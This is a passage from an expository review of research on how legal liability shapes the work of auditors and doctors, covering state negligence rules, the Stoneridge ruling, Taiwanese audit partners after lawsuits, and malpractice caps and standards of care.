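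### State rules on who can sue for negligence

Federal law governs most shareholder suits for securities fraud. State law decides whether a third party (someone other than the client) can sue an auditor for ordinary negligence. *Third-party auditor liability risk and trade credit policies* (Kyiu, Tawiah and colleagues, 2025) describes three standards that state courts use. The table applies them to a bank that demanded audited accounts before making a loan, and to a supplier who later saw the same accounts and sold goods on credit.

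| Standard | Who can sue | The bank | The supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privity | Parties with a contract with the auditor, or a very close link | Only if it had such a link | No |
| Restatement | People for whose use the auditor supplied the information | Yes, if the auditor knew of the loan | Usually not |
| Foreseeability | Anyone the auditor should have expected to rely on the accounts | Yes | Yes |

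According to the Journal of Accountancy, "near privity" requires the auditor to know that a particular third party will rely on the audit for a particular purpose. The auditor must also have done something that connects the auditor to that party.

These rules vary between states and change at different times, which gives researchers a better comparison than a federal law does. In *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting*, Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016) found that financially distressed companies were more likely to receive a going-concern opinion in states where auditors faced more liability. They then used difference-in-differences to study two sudden reductions in liability to third parties, in California in 1992 and in New Jersey in 1995. Auditors became significantly less likely to issue going-concern opinions to companies in those two states, relative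 to companies elsewhere. The federal Act also dates from 1995, but it applied in the comparison states too, so the comparison should remove its effect from the New Jersey result.

As Chang points out, this evidence can't show whether auditors facing more liability do better work or are only more cautious. The study counts warnings but doesn't check how many of the companies later failed.

The comparison between states is also imprecise. Kyiu and colleagues note that a court may hear a case in the client's state, the state of the audit office that did the work, or the state of the firm's head office, but like Anantharaman and colleagues, they had to assign each audit to the client's state. Investors in listed companies mostly sue in federal court, where state negligence rules matter less. Because both problems would tend to make a real effect look smaller, finding that warnings still varied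 with the state rules is fairly strong evidence that auditors pay attention to those rules.

Gaver, Paterson and Pacini (2012), in *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting*, avoided much of this noise by studying unlisted insurers that operated in a single state. Their 3,107 observations from 1993 to 2004 concern loss reserves, the money an insurer sets aside for claims it expects to pay. Struggling insurers tend to set aside too little, which makes them look healthier, but the shortfall was smaller in states with the Restatement or foreseeability standard. More caution probably made accounts more accurate here, because the usual error was setting aside too little. However, the study compared different states rather than following them through a change in the law. States also regulate insurance, and a state that is strict with auditors may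 be strict with insurers too.

### Restatements and the client's own liability

Restatements reflect errors that were later proved, unlike going-concern opinions, which record an auditor's doubt about whether a company will survive. In *Third-party auditor liability and financial restatements*, Al-Hadi, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied 34,409 company-years from 2003 to 2018 and found fewer restatements where state law exposed auditors to more claims. The result also held for restatements that corrected overstated profit, the kind that matters most to investors. It was stronger for companies that faced more litigation risk and for those whose auditors did not specialise in their industry. A difference-in-differences test of increases in liability gave a similar result.

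Less error is the natural explanation, although the threat of lawsuits can also make people keep quiet about errors.

Evidence from another state rule is less encouraging for auditor liability. The Audit Interference Rule limits when an auditor sued by a third party can defend itself by blaming the client's own negligence. Adopting the rule shifts some liability from the client to the auditor, and rejecting it does the reverse. Mayberry, Park and Zhang (2024), in *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality*, say the total liability stays the same. According to a summary of their work from the Fox School of Business, where Park teaches, restatements between 2000 and 2015 became less common after states rejected the rule but did not change significantly after states adopted it.

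Clients with more liability also paid higher audit fees, which the summary interprets as a sign that they wanted more thorough audits. It concludes that clients' fear of lawsuits improves the accounts more than auditors' fear does.

The results support that conclusion, but they do not show that auditors ignore liability. Adopting the rule increases the auditor's exposure and reduces the client's, so auditors could have become more careful while clients became more careless, leaving restatements unchanged. Rejecting the rule has the reverse effect, and in that case the client's extra care evidently outweighed any reduction in the auditor's work. Al-Hadi and colleagues studied rules that expose auditors to more plaintiffs without reducing clients' liability, so their positive result and the null result here can both be right. Legislators may therefore achieve little by making the auditor pay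 instead of the company, even if making both pay reduces errors.

### What lenders, analysts and tax departments did

Several studies use the same changes in state law to look for effects outside the audit. One is *The effect of auditor litigation risk on clients' access to bank debt* (Chy, De Franco and Su, 2021). According to Chang's review of this research, companies became more likely to obtain bank loans after their state increased auditors' liability, and the average amount grew. Su attributes the benefit to better audits and more reliable accounts in *What happens when auditors are sued?*, an article from the Fox School of Business.

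Suppliers responded similarly. Kyiu and colleagues counted 22 states that increased auditors' liability during their sample period and two that reduced it. Companies in the states with increases obtained more trade credit, meaning goods delivered before payment. The researchers tested this result more thoroughly than most studies do. When they assigned companies to states at random but kept the years of the legal changes, the effect disappeared, so a nationwide event in those years is unlikely to explain it. They also found no increase before the law changed, and comparing neighbouring states gave no sign that local economic conditions were responsible.

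More lending is still weak evidence of better audits, because when an auditor becomes easier to sue, a bank or supplier may also be able to recover its money from the auditor if the borrower goes bankrupt. Kyiu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe auditor liability as a form of insurance for suppliers. A lender might therefore lend more against accounts that were no more accurate than before. Investors may value the same insurance. Chang's review mentions US evidence that companies going public had to sell their shares at a larger discount when their auditor was a limited liability partnership.

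The insurance explanation works less well for financial analysts, who publish forecasts rather than lend money. Lu, Sui and colleagues (2025) found that more analysts followed a company after its state increased auditors' liability, particularly when the auditor had a history of poor work. Those analysts were also more likely to forecast revenue and cash flow. This suggests they trusted the accounts more, though their trust could have been mistaken.

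Owusu and Lin (2025), in *Does Auditor Litigation Risk Constrain Corporate Tax Avoidance?*, found less tax avoidance where auditors faced a greater risk of lawsuits, and more in New Jersey and California, where that risk had fallen. The effect was larger at companies short of finance and at those that had already avoided a lot of tax, particularly if one of the largest audit firms audited them. Tax avoidance is often legal and doesn't necessarily involve an error in a company's accounts. The result shows that auditors under legal pressure restrain their clients, which is closer to caution than to detecting errors.

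These studies are only partly independent of one another, because they rely on many of the same court decisions in the same couple of dozen states. If courts tended to expand auditors' liability in states where business was changing for some other reason, that reason could explain the changes in restatements, loans and analyst coverage. Some results will also be significant by chance when many researchers test the same legal changes against many outcomes.

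### The Stoneridge ruling of 2008

In *Stoneridge Investment Partners v. Scientific-Atlanta*, investors sued suppliers that had taken part in sham transactions with a cable company. The US Supreme Court decided that investors could recover from "secondary actors", people and firms that had dealings with a company accused of fraud, only if their own conduct met every legal element of securities fraud. Many lawyers expected the ruling to protect auditors as well, though auditors are a less clear case than suppliers because an auditor signs a public report and investors can say that they relied on it.

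Anna Bergman Brown and three other accounting researchers describe their study of the ruling in *How Has Decreased Litigation Risk Changed U.S. Audit Firm Behavior?*, on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. They chose this ruling because it changed auditors' legal risk without changing their reputations. The two usually change together. A failed audit brings a lawsuit and also drives clients away, so it is hard to tell whether legal risk or reputation makes the firm behave differently.

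Investors seem to have believed that the ruling made it harder to recover money from the largest audit firms, by then the Big Four, and from other leading auditors. The reaction was strongest for clients that already had a high risk of lawsuits, a going-concern opinion or little spare cash. Shareholders of such companies would have the most need for an auditor that could pay damages.

The Big Four then became more likely to accept new clients with a high risk of lawsuits and less likely to drop existing ones. Fees for high-risk clients fell. Auditors also issued them fewer going-concern opinions, which the researchers interpret as lower audit quality.

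The change in clients is the most informative of these results. It matches the prediction in Shavell's model that people do more of a risky activity when they bear less of its cost, and British audit firms that became limited liability partnerships made a similar shift. It also affects the number of audit failures even if auditors remain just as careful, because a firm that overlooks the same proportion of errors will overlook more in total if it audits more companies that are likely to contain them. But risky companies need auditors too, and they may be better off with a large firm than a small one.

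Lower fees could mean that auditors did less work, or that they stopped charging for a risk of lawsuits that had fallen. The financial crisis could also have lowered fees, because companies short of money in 2008 and 2009 bargained harder with their suppliers. The crisis is a less plausible explanation for the fall in warnings, because it should have given auditors more to warn about, and warnings before bankruptcies did increase in those years. But the studies of bankruptcies and the study of Stoneridge looked at different companies. Many companies at high risk of a lawsuit never go bankrupt, so some of the warnings that auditors stopped giving them may have been false alarms.

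### Share offerings and annual reports

US law has long been stricter on auditors of the accounts in a share offering than on auditors of annual reports. Under the Securities Act of 1933, an auditor sued by investors who bought newly offered shares has to prove that it investigated properly, and the investors don't have to prove that it meant to deceive them. Annual reports come under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, whose main fraud provision requires investors to prove that the auditor acted intentionally or recklessly. A company therefore moves from a stricter regime to a milder one soon after it goes public, so researchers can compare audits of the same company under both.

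Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg made this comparison in 2008. Chang reports that they found lower abnormal accruals in the accounts before the offering than in those afterwards, and that most of the earlier ones were negative. Negative abnormal accruals mean that reported profit was lower than the company's circumstances would predict. A company has a strong reason to exaggerate its profit just before it sells shares, but the auditors seem to have prevented that and may have caused profit to be understated. Understating profit is safer for an auditor than overstating it, but it is still inaccurate.

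An offering also changes more than the auditor's liability. Investment banks, lawyers and the securities regulator examine the accounts before the sale, and the company's directors face stricter liability. Companies that go public are often growing fast, and the regressions that estimate abnormal accruals are least reliable for such companies. The design keeps the client constant but can't isolate the auditor's effect on the result.

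### Comparisons between countries

Some researchers have compared countries where auditors face different legal risks. Chang's review lists two studies that found better outcomes for clients of the largest audit firms in countries where the risk was higher. Khurana and Raman (2004) found that these clients could raise money from shareholders more cheaply, and Francis and Wang (2008) found that they reported higher-quality earnings. Chang classifies the audit-fee evidence in Choi, Kim, Liu and Simunic (2008) as not supporting this link between legal risk and better outcomes.

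These comparisons deserve less weight than the American ones. Countries with strict liability for auditors also tend to have effective courts and active securities regulators, and either could improve accounts and reassure shareholders. Cheaper share capital could also reflect the insurance shareholders get from a rich auditor they can easily sue. The fee evidence cannot show whether auditors worked harder, because fees cover risk as well as work.

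### Whether auditors found more errors

Auditors' behaviour changed with the law, whether it made them easier or harder to sue. They issued warnings less often after the federal Act of 1995, after the restrictions in New Jersey and California, and, among risky clients, after Stoneridge. Economic conditions are unlikely to explain all of this, because they would have had to coincide with each legal change, and the state studies had comparison groups. There is therefore good evidence that legal risk affects how willing auditors are to object.

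There is less evidence on errors that later came to light, and it consists of restatements and companies that went bankrupt without a warning. The bankruptcy studies show that missed failures became more common after 1995 and temporarily less common after Enron, but they leave out false alarms. The restatement studies don't have that problem, because an auditor can't prevent a restatement just by adding a warning to the report. However, a cautious auditor can prevent some restatements by insisting on lower profit estimates, without finding anything a bolder colleague would have missed. Chang's review also mentions a study of federal judges' political leanings in which greater legal risk led to more warnings and higher fees but did not improve the accounts.

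Each legal change has different remaining confounders. The 1995 Act changed managers' incentives as well as auditors'. The 2002 Act coincided with a scandal and a new regulator, and Stoneridge with a financial crisis. State negligence rules are the least confounded case, because they change the auditor's exposure to lawsuits but mostly not the client's. In studies of those rules, greater liability was associated with fewer restatements, so it probably improved audited accounts somewhat. A stronger test of detection would count both missed failures and false alarms before and after a state changed its rules.

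## How auditors and doctors work after being sued

A change in the law affects reviewers through the prospect of a lawsuit, while being sued also gives them new information. In Shavell's model, a reviewer who already knew the chance and cost of a suit would have no reason to work differently after one, because the money is already lost and the next review carries the same risk as before. Real reviewers have to guess at these, so a suit may persuade them that lawsuits are more likely or more painful than they had thought, and they then expect a missed error to hurt them more. A suit may also expose a weakness in their methods and so teach them to find errors they used to overlook.

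Researchers have tested three predictions about how professionals work after being sued. If they learn from the lawsuit, they should make fewer errors, ideally both fewer missed failures and fewer false alarms. If they only become more cautious, they should miss fewer failures but raise more false alarms. If poor work comes from habit or temperament, neither kind of error should become rarer. Chang cites a Swedish study by Knechel, Vanstraelen and Zerni (2015) that supports the third prediction. Audit partners who had issued warnings about healthy companies tended to do so again, and partners who had not warned about companies that later failed also tended to repeat their error.

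### Audit firms in the United States

In the United States, where liability for a bad audit falls mainly on the firm, researchers have studied firms and their local offices. *Accounting misstatements following lawsuits against auditors* (Lennox and Li, 2014) found that misstatements became significantly less common among clients of recently sued firms, and more common among clients of firms that hadn't recently been sued. The link between lawsuits and fewer misstatements was stronger in the offices accused of the bad audit than in the same firm's other offices.

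Chang classes this as evidence of learning, but it fits greater caution almost as well, since lower profit estimates also prevent some misstatements. A doctoral dissertation by Schmidt (2009), which Chang summarises, points towards caution. After a suit, clients of the accused offices reported smaller profit-raising abnormal accruals. If auditors had only become better at detecting errors, they would also have corrected accounts that understated profit. The offices also took longer to issue their audit reports, which suggests more work, or at least more hesitation before signing.

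Lawsuits can change the behaviour of auditors who are not sued. *Auditor Litigation* found that the clients of unsued auditors made misstatements less often after another auditor in the same industry was sued. The unsued auditors also charged more and issued more going-concern opinions. They had no failed audit of their own to learn from, so this is mostly deterrence, although they may have learned something from reading about the case. If both sued and unsued auditors become more careful after a lawsuit, comparing the two groups understates its effect.

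### Taiwanese partners who had to defend their own audits

Taiwan offers a more direct test because two partners sign every public company's audit report and both are personally liable for it. A non-profit body, the Securities and Futures Investors Protection Center, brings nearly all group lawsuits on behalf of investors. By August 2024 it listed 94 open or closed cases about false accounts or share prospectuses, and auditors were among the defendants in 78 of them. In the United States, by contrast, Lennox and Li found in later work that lawyers rarely add the auditor to a suit over a company's accounts. Auditors sued in Taiwan are therefore less likely to have been singled out for an especially weak audit.

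Chang tracked both kinds of error from 1999 to 2023 among companies with at least one sign of financial distress, such as a loss or negative cash flow from operations. The sample leaves out the companies whose accounts led to the lawsuits, so it shows how the accused partners audited their other clients. The table gives the unadjusted rates and the d′ they imply.

| Who audited the company | Failing companies warned | Missed failures | Surviving companies warned | d′ |
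|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners never sued | 43 of 104 (41%) | 61 (59%) | 2.4% of 15,498 | 1.8 |
| Sued partners, before the suit | 41 of 100 (41%) | 59 (59%) | 3.5% of 7,655 | 1.6 |
| Sued partners, after the suit | 17 of 29 (59%) | 12 (41%) | 3.1% of 4,735 | 2.1 |

Partners missed fewer failures after being sued, and their false alarms did not change significantly, which in signal-detection terms is better detection. Greater caution alone would have increased the false alarms, so Chang rejects that explanation. Chang concludes that partners learned to recognise failing companies but kept warning about too many healthy ones. They had done this more often than their colleagues even before the suit.

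The weakness of this finding is that only 29 companies failed after their auditor had been sued. At the old rate, the partners would have issued warnings for 12 of them, so the improvement amounts to five companies. Without adjustment, the change is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than most researchers accept.

Chang's regression gives a lower p-value (0.025) after controlling for fifteen characteristics of the auditor and the company, as well as the year and the industry. That is a lot to estimate from 233 failing companies. In the raw figures, the odds that a failing company received a warning roughly doubled after a suit, whereas the regression coefficients imply that they rose about 85-fold. Adjusted and raw odds can differ, but a gap this wide suggests that the model fits its small sample too closely, which would make its p-value less reliable than usual.

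The audits after a suit also come later than those before it, so part of the apparent learning may be an improvement across the whole profession. During the Asian financial crisis, in 1999 and 2000, Taiwanese auditors warned 23 of 84 failing companies. From 2001 they warned 78 of 149, or 52 per cent, not far below the 59 per cent for partners who had been sued. Chang still found the result after allowing for the year of each audit and after excluding the two crisis years.

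Chang also reports that the improvement was concentrated in partners whose client in the lawsuit had gone bankrupt. The evidence for this is thin, because the estimated effects for these partners and the other sued partners were almost the same (3.74 and 3.85), though the second estimate was less certain. The raw figures suggest instead that the partners with a bankrupt client were more cautious. They warned 12 of 19 failing companies and 4.4 per cent of survivors, while the others warned five of ten and 1.9 per cent. Both groups distinguished failing companies from survivors about equally well (d′ of about 2). With so few failures, however, the two groups could easily differ by chance.

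The outcome of the case seems to have affected how often partners raised false alarms. Most partners who waited for a first judgment won, and afterwards they issued warnings about only 2.1 per cent of surviving companies. Chang suggests that winning gave them the confidence to withhold a warning. The sample includes only three failing companies after a partner's win, too few to tell whether this confidence also led partners to miss more failures.

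### Doctors after a malpractice allegation

Among doctors who treat patients, those in emergency departments do work that is fairly close to reviewing. They can miss a problem by sending home a patient with an undetected heart attack, or raise a false alarm by admitting a healthy patient.

*How do Physicians Respond to Malpractice Allegations?* (Carroll, Cutler and Jena, 2021) uses records of patient care and malpractice complaints for all emergency physicians in Florida. A quarter of them faced at least one allegation between 2005 and 2013, according to a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Malpractice Allegations Alter Practice Patterns of Emergency Department Doctors* (2021). The researchers compared these doctors with similar ones who had not been accused. After an allegation, doctors handled 9 per cent fewer discharges, and care cost 5 per cent more per discharge.

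The doctors' reaction looks more like caution than learning from a specific mistake. Their work changed about as much when the patient dropped the accusation as when it ended in a payment. They also did more for patients in general, not only for those with conditions like the one in the complaint. A doctor who had learned from overlooking a type of stroke, for example, would probably change most when the same symptoms appeared again.

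The change could still have helped patients. A doctor with fewer patients has more time for each, and a complaint about one rushed diagnosis may be a good reason to slow down everywhere. Carroll and colleagues measured the amount of care doctors gave, so their results can't show whether doctors caught serious illness more often. Not every speciality responds this way. There is no sign that Florida obstetricians in the 1990s performed more caesarean sections after a claim.

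*Malpractice Allegations and Physician Productivity*, a conference paper with very similar figures for emergency doctors, reports that the doctors stayed in the state but stopped working at the hospital where the alleged negligence had occurred. Some moved from busy hospitals to smaller ones, which explains part of the fall in their patient numbers. The lawsuits may therefore have changed where doctors worked as much as how they worked, and the hospitals they left may have missed the chance to learn from the cases.

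### Luck, departures and firm-wide changes

A reviewer can seem to improve after a lawsuit without having changed. Bad luck seldom repeats, so an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims* (Hyman, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) reports that, of 34,512 American doctors with one paid claim between 2009 and 2013, 88 per cent had no further paid claim in the next five years. A hospital that had sent them all on a course could have reported an 88 per cent success rate, even if the course taught them nothing.

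Of the doctors with one claim in the first period, 12.4 per cent had another in the second, compared with 3.3 per cent of those with no earlier claim. The figure rose to 37 per cent for doctors with three or more earlier claims. So a claim isn't just bad luck, and being sued doesn't bring a doctor's risk down to the average. The pattern doesn't seem to come from lawyers seeking out doctors with past claims, because it was the same in the 19 states that publish doctors' paid claims as in the others.

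This persistence doesn't rule out learning, since the doctors may have started from an even higher risk. In a comparison over a longer period, Hyman and colleagues found that 12.2 per cent of doctors whose only earlier claims were recent had another claim, compared with 8.4 per cent of those whose claims were more than five years old. Doctors may have improved gradually, but the researchers had no data on when doctors left practice, and retired doctors attract few new claims.

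Chang cites work by Ahn and Jensen (2018) in which audit offices whose false alarms had increased tended to have fewer later, and the same was true of missed failures. The usual reading is that offices correct their threshold after an error, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. Regression to the mean is less likely to explain Chang's own result, because outside the cases that led to the lawsuits, the accused partners had missed the same share of failures as their colleagues.

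Some of the improvement at the American firms might have happened without the lawsuits. If lawyers sued auditors after an unusual run of misstatements, some improvement would have followed anyway, most clearly in the accused offices, which is the pattern Lennox and Li found. Their later finding makes this explanation less likely, because restatements didn't significantly predict which auditors were sued, at least among companies already facing a suit. The Florida study has a similar problem. A doctor who sees unusually many patients has more chances to make a mistake, so part of the later fall in patient numbers could be a return to a normal workload.

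Average quality can also rise because the worst reviewers leave, and some sued partners in Taiwan stopped auditing public companies. But Chang's results did not materially change when the sample included only accused partners who continued to sign audits, a restriction that removed just five failing companies and 217 survivors. Sued partners also showed little sign of having dropped their riskiest clients. About 0.6 per cent of their distressed clients failed within a year, the same as for all auditors in the sample from 2001.

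American doctors with several paid claims are more likely than other doctors to give up practice or start working alone, but no more likely to move to a new area. More than nine in ten keep practising even after five claims. So few leave that their departure can't do much to raise the average quality of those who remain, and doctors who move into solo practice have fewer colleagues around to notice their mistakes.

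The improvement may also come from the audit firm. When Chang grouped audits by firm, firms missed significantly fewer failures after their first lawsuit than before it (p = 0.001), while their false alarms did not change significantly. Chang attributes this to tighter quality control. Partners who had been sued personally still improved after the analysis allowed for the change in their firms, which suggests that individuals and firms both responded. However, firms that had been or would be sued audited 93 per cent of the surviving companies. That leaves little to compare them with, so it is hard to separate a firm's reaction to its lawsuit from changes affecting the whole profession.

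Hospitals also try to learn as organisations, through training and risk-management programmes. Schultz, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, found 18 studies of such efforts and rated the evidence as very weak. Some of the studies reported fewer or cheaper claims, but fourteen only compared results before and after, without a control group, so regression to the mean could explain part of the gains. Claims are also a poor measure of what a hospital has learned about safety, because they can fall when staff explain errors better to patients but make just as many.

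## Malpractice liability and harm to patients

The study of Florida's emergency doctors measured how much care they gave after an allegation. Other studies measure harm to patients directly and compare places or periods with different levels of legal risk for doctors. Nearly all of this work is American, because each US state makes its own malpractice law and most have changed it several times. The research mostly concerns treatment, not reviewing, but medicine has far more recorded failures than auditing or engineering, so an effect of liability should be easier to find.

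### How researchers measure a doctor's legal risk

Researchers have studied caps on noneconomic damages, which compensate for pain and suffering, more than any other change in malpractice law. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?*, a 2015 draft, Frakes and Jena note that these damages make up over half of a typical malpractice award. Nearly thirty states had such a cap, and most had adopted it during the 1980s. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) describe other reforms in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* Some states limit punitive damages or lawyers' fees. Others have restricted joint and several liability, or let juries consider money that a patient has already received from a health insurer.

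Insurers pay most awards, and premiums typically don't depend on the individual doctor's record, but a doctor who is sued still loses time and reputation. A cap on damages therefore affects doctors mainly by making lawsuits less likely, since lawyers have less to gain from taking cases. Frakes and Jena cite an estimate by Paik and colleagues that claims fell by about 29 per cent after states adopted caps, although earlier studies disagreed about whether claims fell at all.

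Many studies compare doctors or areas by the number of malpractice claims, the average payment or the price of malpractice insurance, instead of using legal changes. These measures vary a lot, which makes an effect easier to detect, but they may reflect the quality of care as well as influence it.

A few studies look at the standard of care, the level of performance a court expects of a competent doctor. Frakes and Jena compare changing the standard to changing the speed limit, and capping damages to changing the fine for speeding.

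### The 2020 review

Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, searched for studies published between 1990 and November 2019 that related malpractice risk to the quality or results of care. They found 37, of which 28 examined only hospital care. The studies' designs differed too much for a pooled estimate, so they report how many studies found an association. Some studies appear in more than one row of the table.

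| Outcome | Studies | No association | Limited evidence, or an association in some analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths, outside childbirth | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as adverse events and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care.

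A count like this gives the same weight to a study that ruled out an effect as to one that was too imprecise to detect it. Five of the 20 studies of deaths found an association, which is plausible whether or not liability saves lives. If liability had no effect and each study ran one test at the usual 5 per cent level, about one study would find an association by chance, so five would be surprising. But most studies run several tests, and if each ran five independent ones, between four and five studies would find at least one association by chance. Five is also the expected number if liability does save lives and each study had a one-in-four chance of detecting it.

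In *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial published with the review, Sage and Underhill accepted the review's answer but had reservations about the studies behind it. In 21 of the 37 studies, the measure of legal risk included the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance. Negligent doctors attract more claims, so bad care can cause high legal risk. If lawsuits make doctors more careful but the worst hospitals also receive the most lawsuits, the two effects could cancel out, and a researcher would find no association even though liability was preventing harm.

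Studies of legal changes are less vulnerable to this problem, but they assume that doctors notice the change. Sage and Underhill point out that doctors know little about malpractice law in their own state and pick up much of what they believe from rumour and anecdote. They suspect that including subtle legal reforms alongside claims and premiums biased the review towards finding no effect. They also argue that doctors will improve only if they believe good care prevents lawsuits.

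Sage and Underhill doubt that stronger incentives for individuals would achieve much. Research has traced medical error more to the way hospitals organise care than to individual inattention, and most American doctors now work for hospitals or large groups. Sage and Underhill would put more of the liability on the organisation, and Mello and colleagues also support making hospitals primarily responsible for malpractice on their premises.

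### Adverse events after caps on damages

The review's largest group of studies outside childbirth measured harm by deaths, which are easy to count but mostly have little to do with a doctor's carelessness. Frakes and Jena list poverty, living conditions and patients' own risky behaviour among the other causes. If, for example, better care could prevent 5 per cent of the deaths in a state, and a cap on damages raised those preventable deaths by 20 per cent, total deaths would rise by only 1 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. A researcher who could count the preventable deaths separately would see the full 20 per cent rise.

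For this reason, Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, used Patient Safety Indicators. The US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality designed these to identify adverse events during a hospital stay, such as severe tearing in childbirth, from routine discharge records. Zabinski and Black compared the change in hospitals in five states that adopted caps on noneconomic damages between 2003 and 2005 with the change in control states. Patient safety generally worsened after the caps. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, non-fatal incidents increased but deaths after admission to hospital showed no detectable change, so a study of deaths alone would have produced another null result.

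The finding is good evidence that lower liability can lead to more harm, but it has two other possible explanations. Staff who worry less about lawsuits may record complications more openly, which would raise the count without any change in care. Doctors may also accept riskier patients when a bad result is less likely to end in court. Frakes and Jena avoided most surgical indicators because liability might affect who has an operation. They used childbirth injuries instead, since malpractice law has little influence on how many women give birth. Only five states adopted caps, so it is also hard to rule out other changes in those states at the same time.

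In *What are the health consequences associated with differences in medical malpractice liability laws?*, Chen, Floyd and colleagues (2022) studied 67,966 patients in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, who had broken the upper arm near the shoulder in 2011. Surgeons operated on 9 per cent of patients in states that had none of four rules limiting liability, and on 18 per cent in states that had all four. The researchers used these rules to estimate how surgery affected patients who had it only because they lived in a state with lower liability. For each percentage-point rise in the surgery rate, the share of patients treated successfully rose by 0.32 points and the share who died within the year rose by 0.21 points.

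On this estimate, 100 additional operations would lead to 32 more successes and 21 more deaths. The number of deaths is hard to believe, because only 7 per cent of all surgical patients died. The additional patients would have to be extraordinarily frail, or the states must differ in other ways that affect survival. States with all four rules were mostly in the South and had somewhat sicker patients. Chen and colleagues controlled for the differences they could measure, but they compared states in a single year and did not follow a change in the law. They describe their results as an upper bound. The direction is still plausible, because lower liability could increase both harm and benefit if surgeons take on more difficult cases.

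### Births and the question of who pays

Childbirth gives researchers many comparable patients and a record of every case. In *First Do No Harm* (2008), Currie and MacLeod used US birth records from 1989 to 2001 to compare several kinds of liability reform. Complications of labour and caesarean sections both became more common after states capped noneconomic damages, and less common after states reformed joint and several liability (the "deep pockets rule").

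These results seem contradictory, but they make more sense given that reforms differ in whose liability they reduce. Suppose a court finds an obstetrician 60 per cent responsible for a birth injury and the hospital 40 per cent. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole award from the hospital, which usually has more money. After a reform that ends this rule, the obstetrician's 60 per cent has to come from the obstetrician or the obstetrician's insurer. The reform therefore protects the hospital and leaves the doctor with more to lose. The 1995 Reform Act protected large audit firms in the same way.

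Other studies of births give this explanation some support. Courtemanche and Garuccio counted six results in which reforms of joint and several liability improved birth outcomes, three with no detectable effect and none in which outcomes worsened. However, the six results come from only four papers. In one of those papers, Malak and Yang found improvements among higher-risk pregnancies but not among lower-risk ones.

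The evidence on caps is less consistent. Most of the studies that Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed found that noneconomic caps had little or no effect on infant deaths or complications. Iizuka (2013) found more injuries to mothers and babies after states capped punitive damages or let juries consider insurance payments, but no such increase after noneconomic caps. Frakes and Jena point out that this is odd, because noneconomic caps arguably reduce legal pressure more than the other reforms do. If injuries rose because doctors feared lawsuits less, noneconomic caps should have had the clearest effect.

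### Changing the standard of care

A cap on damages does not change the definition of negligence. American courts have generally defined negligence by custom, so a doctor who did what other doctors do is not negligent. States used to compare a doctor with others in the same locality, but most adopted a national standard in the second half of the twentieth century. After that, a doctor in an area with poor care could lose a lawsuit for following local habits, while doctors in areas with unusually good care could legally do less than their neighbours did.

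Frakes and Jena used this change to study the effects of both raising and lowering the standard. About 16 states switched between 1977 and 2005, the period covered by their hospital records. The table shows estimates from their 2015 draft for states where care was initially worse than the national average. The draft reports changes in logarithms as percentages, which exaggerates large falls, so the table converts them to ordinary percentages.

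| Outcome | Basic comparison | With other controls and each state's own trend | 95% interval for the second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | −7% | −10% | −23% to +7% |
| Avoidable hospital admissions | −42% | −29% | −37% to −20% |
| Severe tearing in childbirth | −33% | −26% | −49% to +8% |
| Preventable complications of delivery | −33% | −34% | −47% to −19% |

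Of these measures, avoidable admissions most closely resemble failures that a reviewer missed. They are emergencies that good care outside hospital should have prevented, such as a ruptured appendix. Many ruptures happen because patients wait too long to see a doctor, but some happen because a doctor sent home a patient with early appendicitis.

Doctors in states that started with better care did not seem to lower their standards when the law allowed it. Frakes and Jena also found no significant decline in quality after caps on noneconomic damages. The estimated effects were small, with fairly narrow confidence intervals. They state their main result more cautiously in the published study (2016) than in the draft, writing that quality "may improve" when the law demands more.

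The theory of negligence predicts much of this. In the earlier example with six possible checks, any damages above $3.2m made the reviewer do the five that the court required, so a cap that reduced damages from $10m to $5m would change nothing. If the court expected only three checks, the reviewer would do three, and raising the standard to five would add two more. So changing the standard can affect care a great deal even where changing the size of the penalty has little effect. The theory fits less well in the states where care was already good, because a purely self-interested doctor would have relaxed once the law allowed it. Professional pride and habit may explain why doctors there didn't.

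A standard based on custom also limits how much liability can improve care. It can push a careless doctor towards what colleagues already do, but it gives nobody a reason to do better than the profession as a whole. Frakes and Jena suggest that courts could judge doctors against evidence-based clinical guidelines. Their results come from a change from one custom-based standard to another, so they are only indirect evidence of how well this would work.

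There are two reasons to doubt estimates this large. First, doctors who know little about malpractice law seem unlikely to reduce avoidable admissions by a third because of a rule about expert witnesses, unless hospitals or insurers pass the message on. The second is regression to the mean. The average state had about 600 deliveries a year in the sample, and severe tearing occurred in about 4 per cent of them, or 24 cases. Chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about five. Some states will therefore have started with a bad record partly through bad luck and improved regardless of the law. When Frakes and Jena allow for each state's own trend, which deals with part of this problem, the results for avoidable admissions and delivery complications remain strong, but those for deaths and tearing are no longer statistically significant.

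The finding that quality didn't fall in the better states is also imprecise. Combining the draft's coefficients gives a rise in hospital deaths of 5 to 11 per cent in those states, depending on the controls. These estimates are noisy, so they are weak evidence of harm, but they don't rule it out.

### Whether null results mean no effect

A null result is informative only if legal risk changed enough to matter and the study could have detected the consequences. Caps seem to have changed legal risk enough, though not by a wide margin. Among the better-designed studies of caps and of tort reform in general, Courtemanche and Garuccio counted ten findings of lower malpractice risk, three of no change and none of higher risk. But a 29 per cent fall in claims leaves doctors facing most of the legal risk they faced before. Studies of caps are therefore evidence about the effects of weakening liability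 somewhat, and provide very little evidence about the effects of removing it. Military hospitals provide a more extreme test because some patients there can't sue, and researchers found no effect of this on birth outcomes.

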